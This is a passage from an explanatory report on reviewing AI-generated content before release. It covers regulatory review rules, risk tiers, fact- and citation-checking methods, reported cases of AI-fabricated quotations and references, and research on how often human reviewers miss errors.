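The notice also contains rare figures on how often approved material is noncompliant. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first using them, and found 10% noncompliant. Of the 4,501 that firms filed before use, 24% were noncompliant. The rule requires a principal to approve a communication before the firm files it, so a principal should already have approved nearly all of these. "Noncompliant" includes technical faults as well as misleading claims, and the figures don't separate AI-generated material from the rest. Even so, requiring somebody to approve everything clearly lets a lot of noncompliant material through.

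Among communications filed before use, about four-fifths of the noncompliant items came from firms in their first year of filing. These firms filed 1,295 communications, of which 69% were noncompliant. The rate was 13% for the 1,315 communications that contained a fund company's own performance rankings or comparisons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because new firms have to file everything they distribute widely and established firms file only certain kinds. But it shows that the likelihood of error can vary widely, which sorting by consequence doesn't take into account. The insurer could therefore give a new team, agency or AI tool extra review for its first few months, whatever the tier of its content.

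Comments on the proposal show what firms would have to work out for themselves. Collins, in *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, supports a risk-based approach because representatives and outside parties can now create so much content relative to the number of compliance staff, but asks FINRA to explain how a firm should carry out and document it. Gupta, in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, thinks that a firm should have to demonstrate control over the system that produces the content, and that the choice between advance approval and risk-based supervision is the wrong one to debate. This is a strong argument for knowing which items came from AI. Firms still need tiers, though, because even a well-controlled system will sometimes make mistakes, and some will matter more than others.

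### Certifying the final form of medicines advertising

Drug companies in the UK have less freedom than FINRA's proposal would give brokers. Under the PMCPA's *2024 ABPI Code* (2024), the pharmaceutical industry's code of practice, a company may not issue promotional material until one person has certified its final form, "to which no subsequent amendments will be made". That person must be a doctor or a pharmacist registered in the UK (or a dentist, for dental products) and can't be the person responsible for creating the material. The company must give the medicines regulator the names of its signatories in advance.

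The signatory certifies that they believe the material follows the advertising rules, does not conflict with the medicine's official authorisation and presents the facts fairly and truthfully. The company must have material recertified at least every two years while it remains in use. If the signatory certifies an electronic version of a leaflet, somebody must also examine the printed copy before anyone uses it. A good proofreader can do this, because it only involves checking that the print matches what the signatory saw.

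The code also has a lighter control. Press releases, corporate advertising and written answers to unsolicited questions from the public don't normally need a certificate, but a suitably qualified person should examine them. The control depends on how the company uses the item, so a company that uses a non-promotional item to promote a medicine must have that item certified, even if the wording hasn't changed.

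Certifying content in its final form is harder when a website can use AI to assemble a different page for each visitor. For websites and other dynamic content, the code does not require the company to certify every possible combination, but each piece must comply when it stands alone, and the signatory must consider the context in which it will appear. That works if software chooses among finished pieces. It is hard to see how it could work for a chatbot that writes new sentences for every reader, because there would be nothing finished to certify. Companies also cannot rely solely on AI to certify content, according to guidance from the PMCPA (2025), the authority that administers the code.

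### NIST's advice rates systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves far more to the organisation. Its generative AI profile, published in July 2024 to accompany its general framework for managing AI risk, is voluntary. It suggests factors for setting risk tiers, including harm to public safety or fundamental rights, untruthful output, possible misuse and how reliably the system performs over time. Organisations can keep their existing tiers or revise them for generative AI, which NIST says may call for more human review, more documentation and closer attention from management. NIST doesn't prescribe the number of tiers or the length of a review.

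The profile's tiers are mainly for AI systems, whereas the insurer's tiers are for content. The same drafting tool may write the insurer's lunch invitations and its letters to the regulator. The insurer can use a rating for the tool to decide who may use it and how thoroughly to test it first, but not how long somebody should spend on a particular letter. Content tiers, however, would not show that the tool stores customer data insecurely, so the insurer needs both kinds of tier. The inventory of generative AI systems that NIST advises keeping would complement a list of content streams.

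No FINRA rule requires US brokers to follow the profile, and FINRA only lists NIST among its additional resources. FINRA's own advice on agents is similar in spirit. It suggests that firms fit supervision to the type and scope of each agent and consider where a person should be involved. A partnership involving the US Treasury has also published a risk framework for the financial sector, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*.

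### How tiers go wrong

Items tend to end up in the wrong tier, usually one that is too low. The person who wants to send an item often chooses its tier, and a lower tier means a shorter wait. If the insurer's marketing team labelled 30 of the 90 public articles as customer messages, it would save seven hours of review a week. Staff would notice the time saved but not the errors that reviewers might have caught in those hours. Items can also end up in the wrong tier when people reuse them. For example, if an employee writes a rough note about flood cover for colleagues and someone pastes it into an email to a customer, the customer relies on text that had two minutes' review.

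To slow the drift, the insurer can fix the tier for each stream in advance, let anyone move an item up, and require a second person to agree before an item moves down. It can also follow the medicines code on reuse and review a note again when someone uses it for a new purpose. Someone outside the team should occasionally check a few items from the lower tiers to see whether they belong there.

Drift in the other direction, toward more review, often follows an incident. For example, after a message goes out with a wrong deadline, a worried manager may order the full procedure for every customer message. Managers are rarely blamed for requiring too much review, so the order tends to stay in place. Giving all 300 customer messages tier 3's 20-minute review would raise the weekly load from 100 hours to 170. Putting all 1,000 items in tier 4 would take 2,000 hours a week, or about 50 full-time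 reviewers.

The insurer won't hire 50 reviewers, so its existing reviewers will read faster. If they spread their 100 hours evenly, each item gets six minutes, which is three times what an internal note needs but a twentieth of what a legal document needs. Putting everything in a single high tier can therefore leave the most dangerous documents with less protection than before, even though the written policy looks stricter.

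Still, a uniform rule is easy to explain and audit, and nobody can avoid it by choosing a convenient label. A small firm that publishes five items a week can reasonably review them all in full. The insurer has too much content for that, and a manager who wants to move a stream to a stricter level of review should first explain what reviewers will do with the extra minutes. If the reviewer missed the wrong deadline because they never opened the policy, a 20-minute review without the policy won't catch the error either.

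## Checking facts, sources and media before release

The insurer's specialist has 20 minutes to review a public article. To check the facts, the specialist has to compare each claim, one at a time, with a source outside the article. Reading the article twice would use up the 20 minutes and probably improve the prose, but the specialist could still miss a wrong number in a well-written sentence.

### Claim by claim

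Suppose an employee has used AI to draft an article about burst pipes for the insurer's website. It includes this paragraph, in which all the figures are illustrative:

> Burst pipes caused 1,200 of the 4,000 home claims we received last winter, or 35%. A plumbers' association found that most of these homes had no pipe insulation. "Every household should know where its stopcock is," said the association's chair. Customers have 60 days to report a leak.

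The specialist first marks every claim that could be false. The four sentences contain at least eight. The easiest to miss is in the word "these", which turns the association's finding into one about the insurer's own customers. Headlines, captions and chart labels can contain claims too.

Next, the specialist must read each source itself, because an AI-written summary may contain the same mistake as the draft. Here the draft doesn't name the study, so the specialist asks the employee for it. A specialist who looks for a substitute will usually find something that roughly fits, but the article will then cite a document its writer never read.

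If the study exists, the specialist looks for the passage that supports the claim. If the association had asked 300 plumbers what they usually see on the job, the study would be evidence of plumbers' impressions, so the specialist would have to delete the sentence about the insurer's customers.

The specialist then recalculates the percentage and finds that 1,200 out of 4,000 is 30%. Both counts also need checking against the claims database, because double-counted claims can make the percentage wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

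The insurer needs to compare the quotation word for word with the original, and check the speaker's name and the sentences on either side. If nobody can find the original, the insurer can either drop the quotation or ask the chair to confirm the words.

A reviewer with 20 minutes to check an article containing 20 claims has one minute per claim on average. That is plenty of time to compare a deadline with the policy, but hardly enough to check a claim against a long study. The quickest solution is often to cut the claim. For example, an article about burst pipes can do without an association's finding.

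### What five rounds of editing missed

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and what people believe, came out in May 2026. Five days later a New York Times reporter asked about the source of one quotation, and two days after that the paper reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says 26 quotations failed scrutiny. One of them attributed a statement to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never made.

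The manuscript had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations in the book, which has over 400. Dead links and false article identifiers were easy to spot, according to Rosenbaum, but some errors that "read cleanly" survived.

An editor working on style checks whether a sentence is clear and fits the passage around it. An invented quotation easily passes that check because the AI system produced it to fit. The 4,000 changes don't measure how many quotations anyone looked up. Polishing may even make errors harder to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on the limits of human review, cites research showing that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to read.

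Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and believes that the AI "fixed" some quotations. He is explaining his own mistakes, so his account deserves some caution. But if he is right, a quotation that was accurate in an early draft could be wrong in a later one. It is therefore safest to check quotations after the last rewrite.

### The KPMG and PwC reports

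In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, checked all 45 of the report's citations for *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Only five accurately pointed to real sources. In 28 cases, the citation seemed to refer to a real source but had a paraphrased title, a wrong author or some other false detail. The other 12 were too vague to trace.

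The investigators also judged whether each source they could trace supported KPMG's claim. Combining their two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Real source, false details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Untraceable (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Accurate citations usually led to sources that didn't fully support the claim, though garbled ones quite often led to sources that did. One footnote about AI agents at the telecoms company KPN led to a Microsoft article in which the agents are human. Another led to a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company that doesn't mention AI.

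GPTZero profits when people worry about citations, and it had to guess at some of the matches. But the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed what KPMG had written about them.

KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. In a statement quoted in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, the firm said it expects staff to follow its guidelines on AI, including human checks of content and sources. Like Sullivan & Cromwell, KPMG already had a rule that should have caught the errors. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) adds that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, or how much.

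The next instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covered four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) is dated 29 July, and more press coverage followed in August. Only four citations met GPTZero's definition of an AI-made reference, so on that measure the reports look far better than KPMG's.

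The claims, however, did not always match the sources cited for them. In *Transforming Governance*, PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse. The footnotes lead to three government websites and another company's press release, none of which mentions it. PwC Australia did run surveys under that name, but they seem to have been different from the framework. In another report, PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars. The figure in the International Energy Agency report it cited is 3.58 million.

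TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reports that PwC told the Financial Times it has quality control processes and expects everyone to follow them. The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* quotes the firm as saying it is "updating a limited number of supporting citations". Updating citations would fix a true claim with a bad source, but it would not correct the incorrect figure of 13 million.

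### How often invented references get through

The best running count of AI fabrications comes from court cases, because courts publish their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists cases in which a party relied on material that AI had made up, usually citations. His list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company blog Vaquill (2026). eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the count at 690 in mid-December 2025, up from 149 that June. The list therefore grew by just under three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day after that.

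Charlotin warns that *AI Hallucination Cases* covers court decisions, not all fake citations in filings. It omits any that no judge has noticed. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. The total therefore gives little idea of how often law firms file fake citations.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched this year's published judgments in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented. In another case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim statement that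 would make a judge weep.

Academic conferences have the same problem. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* describes another GPTZero investigation, which covered 300 papers submitted to the conference ICLR. Fifty had at least one obviously invented citation, and most of the three to five experts who reviewed each paper had missed it. The conference may have rejected some of these submissions for other reasons.

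The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It estimates that the four collections studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. When preprints containing invented references were later published in journals, 85.3% of those references remained.

They also found that most affected papers have one or a few invented references among many real ones, so spot checks are unreliable. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of picking it.

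### What software can check

Software could look up all 50 references in seconds. Zhao and colleagues used a program to extract each reference's title and search for it in two large indexes of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the unmatched references they inspected were non-academic sources, such as news articles, or had titles the program had misread. After some cleaning, 1.54% remained unmatched, which they searched for in Google Scholar.

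Even then, they estimated invented references only from the increase in the unmatched share since before ChatGPT, and did not call any particular reference invented. By August 2025 that increase was 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv. Most references that fail a first lookup are therefore real, and a reviewer should treat a failure as a reason to look further. The method also checks only the title, so a reference that gives a real paper a made-up author would pass.

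A program can screen for invented references without an index by looking only at how each reference is written. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters (2026)* tested one that uses clues such as the number of authors, since invented references tend to list fewer. Given one real and one invented reference from an AI model that was new to the program, it would rank the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which references to look up first, but not to establish whether a reference is real.

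Arithmetic is easier to check because a script can recalculate every percentage and total. In the burst-pipe article, this would have caught the incorrect 35%, but not a claim that had been counted twice. Software can also search a source for the exact words of a quotation if it has the full text. It would have flagged the words that Swisher never said, but it would pass a real sentence that the speaker repeated only to disagree with it.

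The insurer could also keep a list of banned phrases, such as "guaranteed payout" and "covers all water damage", and block any article that contains them. The list would miss similar promises in different words, such as "You'll never pay for a leak again".

Some AI research tools are designed to prevent invented references, as Tay (2025) describes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The AI model inserts only the identifier of a document that the tool has retrieved. Ordinary software then confirms that the identifier is in the database and fills in the author, title and date. Tay says this virtually eliminates invented references but can't prevent claims that misrepresent the cited work. The article about human agents at KPN would have passed all of these checks.

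### A second AI model as checker

An AI model can read a source to judge whether it supports a claim. A second model could go through the plumbers' study in seconds, find the relevant passage and flag that it concerns plumbers' impressions. This check is also cheap enough to run on every claim in every article.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that citation accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three of the ten models tested agreed on a citation. GPTZero says its checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but also flags some real ones it can't find online, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. Both figures concern the citations, not the claims they support.

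Results on harder tasks are worse. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though these tools retrieve real documents before they answer. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different answers to the same prompt.

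An AI model that checks a draft may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 newer models. Most of the effects had faded, but AI judges' tendency to favour their own output had grown stronger. An organisation that wants a second opinion should at least get it from a different developer's model.

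Naito objects to using AI checkers at all, because they make mistakes and so someone has to check them too. On this view, a person who approves an item because the checker passed it is certifying something nobody has reviewed. That seems too strict, since organisations already rely on human reviewers, who also make mistakes. But the organisation needs to know the checker's error rate, and none of the figures above shows how often a current model accepts a source that doesn't support the claim. The insurer could measure this itself by testing the checker on old articles with known errors.

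Suppose it does, and finds that the checker flags 90% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones (these figures are also illustrative). The insurer's 90 public articles a week contain 20 claims each, and its specialists take 30 hours to check all 1,800. If 40 of the claims are wrong, the checker flags 36 of them and 88 right ones. Looking into all 124 takes about two hours.

The insurer would do better to still have a specialist check every claim, and to use the checker's flags to decide which claims need more than a minute. Checking only the flagged claims would save 28 hours a week, but the insurer would then publish four wrong claims a week that no person had compared with a source, one of which might misstate a deadline.

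### Are invented references disappearing?

In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to two recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and report that these models rarely made anything up, though some others still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets their results as showing that the best models' fabrication rate is at or close to zero.

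Other results from 2026 point the other way. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites a preprint in which the rate of invented citations ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models. The questions asked may explain part of the difference. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions a 2025 study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated on topics where scientists broadly agree. Queen and Zou also find that made-up answers in niche fields have become less common but still occur.

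Published work has shown no such improvement. Tay summarises an audit in the Lancet in which the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. This doesn't refute Queen and Zou, because authors wrote those papers months before publication, often no doubt with older or free tools. Charlotin's list also lags, because a judge first has to notice a false citation and rule on it.

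An employee who uses one of the best current models will therefore probably see few invented references. The insurer can't assume the same of text from an advertising agency or an outside lawyer, because it doesn't know what tools they use. Looking up references takes almost no effort once software does it, so there is little reason to stop. The specialists' time is better used to check whether real sources support the claims. The PwC reports mostly failed in this respect, and having fewer invented references won't prevent that problem.

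### Images, audio and video

A picture can mislead people even if it contains no text for a reviewer to check. Suppose the insurer wants to illustrate the burst-pipe article with an AI-generated picture of a family in a flooded kitchen. The reviewer has to consider whether it shows a real person, whether the insurer has the right to use it, and what customers will think it shows.

Before an insurer releases an AI-generated advertisement, the reviewer checks whether it depicts real people by asking for the prompt and any pictures the employee uploaded with it. If the prompt names a television presenter, the resemblance is deliberate. A reverse image search may find an unintended likeness, but it won't reveal that the father in the advertisement looks like a customer in Leeds. If viewers could recognise someone, the insurer should have that person's consent for this particular use. A colleague's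 agreement to appear in the staff newsletter does not cover an advertisement. The same applies to voices. A cloned voice speaking a new sentence is much like an invented quotation, so the speaker should approve the script as well.

Rights problems can come from an AI tool's inputs as well as its output. An employee may have uploaded a photographer's picture as a reference for the new image. The tool's terms may rule out commercial use, and they can differ between the free and paid versions. The reviewer also checks the output for logos, cartoon characters, paintings in the background and, in videos, music.

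A picture can mislead because of where it appears. A generic picture of a flooded kitchen probably fools nobody on its own. The same picture would pass for a news photograph under a headline about last week's flood in a named town, and it would suggest that an insurer had restored a real customer's home if it appeared beside a picture of a spotless kitchen. The reviewer needs to see the finished page, including the headline, caption and crop.

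Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires organisations to disclose deepfakes, which include AI-generated images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. But a customer who saw the label "AI-generated" under the images of the two kitchens still wouldn't know whether repairs usually turn out that well.

For audio and video, the specialist checks the claims in the script before anyone records it, because a sentence is easier to change then. Somebody still has to play the finished file to the end, because a synthetic voice may make "fifteen days" sound like "fifty days", and a video can show a plumber turning the wrong valve while the narrator describes the right one.

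Some files carry data about which tools made or edited them, which can help a reviewer who doubts where a picture came from. Missing data proves little, because many websites remove it when someone uploads a file. Proof that a camera took the picture is not enough either, because a real photograph of a different flood would mislead customers as badly as a fake one.

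## How reliably human reviewers catch errors

A specialist who checks every claim against its source will still miss some errors, and the insurer can't tell how many from the ones the specialist reports. It needs to know the *detection rate*, the share of flawed items in which a reviewer finds the error. Researchers measure this by planting errors and counting how many of them people notice. In recent experiments with AI output, people often missed most of the errors.

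### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, their paper on "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Some participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, while they worked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Participants could still enter any answer they liked.

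In the first study, 121 of the 359 participants had no chatbot. The others consulted one on just over half of the puzzles and adopted 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they did not consult it.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

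In the second study, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of right answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. With or without the limit, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers nearly three-quarters of the time. But those with the limit who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one.

In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback, but still adopted more than half. Across all three studies, which had 1,372 participants including a small extra online group, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time.

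The participants were solving puzzles, not reviewing documents, and they may have consulted the chatbot mostly on puzzles they found hard. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, which makes it much less reliable than the tools most people use at work. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

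Based on the first study's figures, access to the chatbot would have raised the average score if the chatbot had been right more than about 36% of the time. Trusting a good AI system can therefore work well for someone who just wants answers, but not for a reviewer, who can improve only the items the system got wrong.

### Professionals reviewing drafts

Doctors reviewing AI-written text did not do much better. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, physicians failed to correct two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

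This is close to what the insurer's specialists do with customer messages. The experiment was small, and the physicians might have taken more care with real patients. But they had the relevant training, and the drafts were much shorter than a report or a court filing.

Researchers at the consulting firm BCG and Boston University tested whether it matters who managers think wrote a document. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) set out the design in advance. All the managers would review the same drafts with planted errors, but some would be told that the author was an AI tool, some a human employee, and some "ALEX-3, an AI employee". The study covered more than 1,200 managers in finance and human resources, who had 20 minutes to review five documents.

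Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report that managers found 18% fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had done the work. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which the supposed author generally made little difference and the managers who caught substantially fewer errors worked at companies that already put AI agents on their organisation charts. This problem is probably not the first priority for an insurer that has never given its AI system a job title.

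The label also affected who felt responsible. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that managers who reviewed an AI employee's work were more likely to blame the AI for mistakes and to ask a colleague to recheck the document.

Some evidence shows distrust of AI rather than too much trust. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated, whether or not it was true. This suspicion doesn't help a reviewer much, because it applies to correct and incorrect sentences alike. Telling the insurer's specialist which errors to look for may therefore help more than just saying that AI wrote an article.

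### Automation bias and rare errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A specialist may overlook a wrong deadline because the AI checker didn't flag it, or change a correct deadline because the AI system suggests another. In both cases the specialist could have checked the policy but didn't. Shaw and Nave consider cognitive surrender broader, because the person stops reasoning about the question at all.

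The problem is much older than chatbots. Naito recalls the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people with the work that suits them least, which is watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they are in a system that usually works. One reason is that warning signs are more often false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that an odd-looking sentence appears in 60% of articles that contain an error and in 10% of those that don't. If half of all articles contained an error, 86% of the articles with an odd sentence would be wrong. If only 5% of all articles did, that figure would fall to 24%. A reviewer who checked the source each time would find nothing wrong in about three cases out of four, and after a few months might well stop checking, even while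 still noticing the odd sentences.

The experiments may overstate how well people review in ordinary work. The chatbot in the puzzle studies was wrong about half the time, and 22% of the physicians' drafts contained an error. If only one draft in twenty had been wrong, the physicians would probably have missed an even larger share of the errors.

Lack of time also weakens review. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion may change other parts of the job too, but promoted examiners have more experience, which ought to improve their work.

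It makes sense that hurried examiners become more lenient, because they need a reason to refuse a patent, such as an earlier invention, and they find fewer in a short search. The insurer's specialist is in the same position, since an article normally goes ahead unless the specialist finds something wrong with it.

### What gets past the insurer's reviewers

The insurer publishes 90 articles and marketing claims a week in tier 3. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% contain an error serious enough to mislead a customer, and that the specialists catch 60% of these, nearly twice the physicians' rate. Then 4.5 items a week have such an error, the specialists catch 2.7, and the insurer publishes the other 1.8.

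If *V* is the number of items, *p* the share with an error and *d* the detection rate, reviewers miss *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*) wrong items. The insurer's managers mostly see the ones reviewers catch, *V* × *p* × *d*. If fatigue cut the specialists' detection rate from 60% to the physicians' one in three, they would report 1.5 errors a week instead of 2.7. A manager might conclude that the AI system had improved, even though the number of wrong items reaching customers had risen from 1.8 to 3 a week.

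Improving the AI system can also reduce the errors that get past review by less than expected. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 2.5%, but the specialists, who now seldom find errors, become less careful and catch only 30% of them. About 1.6 wrong items would still go out each week.

Many organisations respond to missed errors by adding a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on which errors the second reviewer finds.

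| Review of the 90 items | Wrong items caught | Wrong items released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| A second, fully independent reviewer, who catches 60% of what the first missed | 3.78 | 0.72 |
| A second reviewer who catches only 25% of what the first missed | 3.15 | 1.35 |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because the errors left after the first review tend to be the hard ones. Suppose 60% of the errors are easy, such as a premium that differs from the one in the policy, and a specialist has a 90% chance of catching each. The other 40% are hard, such as a citation of a real study that doesn't support the claim, and a specialist has a 15% chance of catching each. On average, the first specialist catches 60% of all the errors, but 1.53 of the 1.8 that remain are hard. A second specialist with the same skill would catch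 only about 26% of the remaining errors, even without knowing the first one's conclusions.

The physicians' results don't show this pattern. At least 13 of the 20 missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts, and the average was also about 13, so the errors were about equally hard to catch. If that were true of all errors, two physicians working separately would do nearly as well as full independence predicts. But four errors are too few to establish this, and an insurer's errors range from wrong numbers to subtle misreadings of a study.

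In an office, the second reviewer usually knows what the first one thought, and each may rely on the other to look closely. If this reliance lowered the first reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 50%, and the second caught a quarter of the errors the first missed, 1.69 wrong items would go out each week. The insurer would have doubled its review time but barely reduced the number of wrong items it sent out.

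A second reviewer is more useful when given a different job from the first. For example, the first specialist could check the whole article, while the second looks up each quotation and figure without seeing the rest of the article or the first reviewer's notes.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Shaw and Nave's third study gives the best evidence for any remedy, since it assigned people at random and the rate at which they rejected wrong answers doubled. It tested money and feedback together, so it doesn't show which made the difference. Feedback is also hard to arrange at work, because the insurer usually doesn't know which articles contain errors unless it plants them itself.

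Suppose the insurer changes one fact in each of four correct articles a week and afterwards tells the specialists which changes they missed. If they find 24 of the 40 errors planted over ten weeks, their detection rate is about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a rate as low as the physicians', but not to rank individual specialists. The planted errors also raise the share of articles containing an error from 5% to about 9%.

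Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before release, or they will mislead customers. The insurer should base the planted errors on mistakes it has made before. If it plants only wrong numbers, it won't learn whether specialists notice a misused study.

*Reviewing before seeing the AI system's answer* has indirect support. In the first puzzle study, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those whose chatbot was wrong solved 31.5%, so a wrong answer was worse than no help. But the study didn't test people who wrote down their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. The insurer can still use the idea with little effort. Before opening a letter, the specialist looks up the deadline in the policy and writes down "60 days". A specialist can't do this for all 20 claims in an article, but could do it for the two or three that would cause the most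 harm if wrong.

*Requiring reviewers to open the sources* makes strong logical sense, as the invented quotations in Rosenbaum's book showed, but people skip the step. Macurova Krizova of Czech Television told the Reuters Institute that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets". An instruction to check sources, like the one at Sullivan & Cromwell, is therefore not enough. The insurer could ask the specialist for something found only in the source, such as the sentence that supports the claim.

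Reviewers may also need to know what kinds of error to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. Without guidance, no more than three mentioned any particular type of invented content, and one noticed false citation details only because the expert's own name was wrong. With a list of error types to work through, five found invented citation information. The sample is small, but a list takes very little effort to provide.

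The list should let the reviewer answer "could not confirm". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A specialist who has to choose between "right" and "wrong" may well choose "right" for a claim they couldn't trace.

The evidence for *limiting session length* is weaker. People can't sustain close attention indefinitely, and Scroll limited its staff's review of AI-assisted work because of fatigue. Neither fact shows whether the insurer's specialists should stop after one hour or three. The insurer could find out by comparing how many planted errors they catch early and late in a session. Shorter sessions will only help if specialists still spend as long on each article. If they have to review the same number of articles in less time, the patent study suggests that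 they will miss more errors.

*Showing the AI system's explanation* has the least support. Naito notes that attempts to reduce automation bias with explanations have often failed. In the puzzle studies, the chatbot explained its wrong answers too, and people mostly adopted those answers. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and the reviewer may check whether the explanation makes sense instead of whether the claim is true. An explanation that points to an exact passage in the policy is more useful, if the specialist reads that passage.

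Confidence scores have a similar weakness, although Shaw and Nave suggest they might encourage people to think. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect persisted after the AI was gone, and feedback only partly reduced it. A score could therefore help if it is low when the AI is likely to be wrong, but a high score on a wrong answer would make the reviewer more confident in the mistake.

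### The case for imperfect review

Review is still useful even though it misses errors. Without it, all 4.5 wrong items a week would reach the insurer's customers. At a detection rate of 60%, the specialists stop about 140 a year, and even at the physicians' rate they would stop 78. Some of those errors would have led a customer to lose a valid claim. Catching an error can also help the insurer find others caused by the same faulty prompt.

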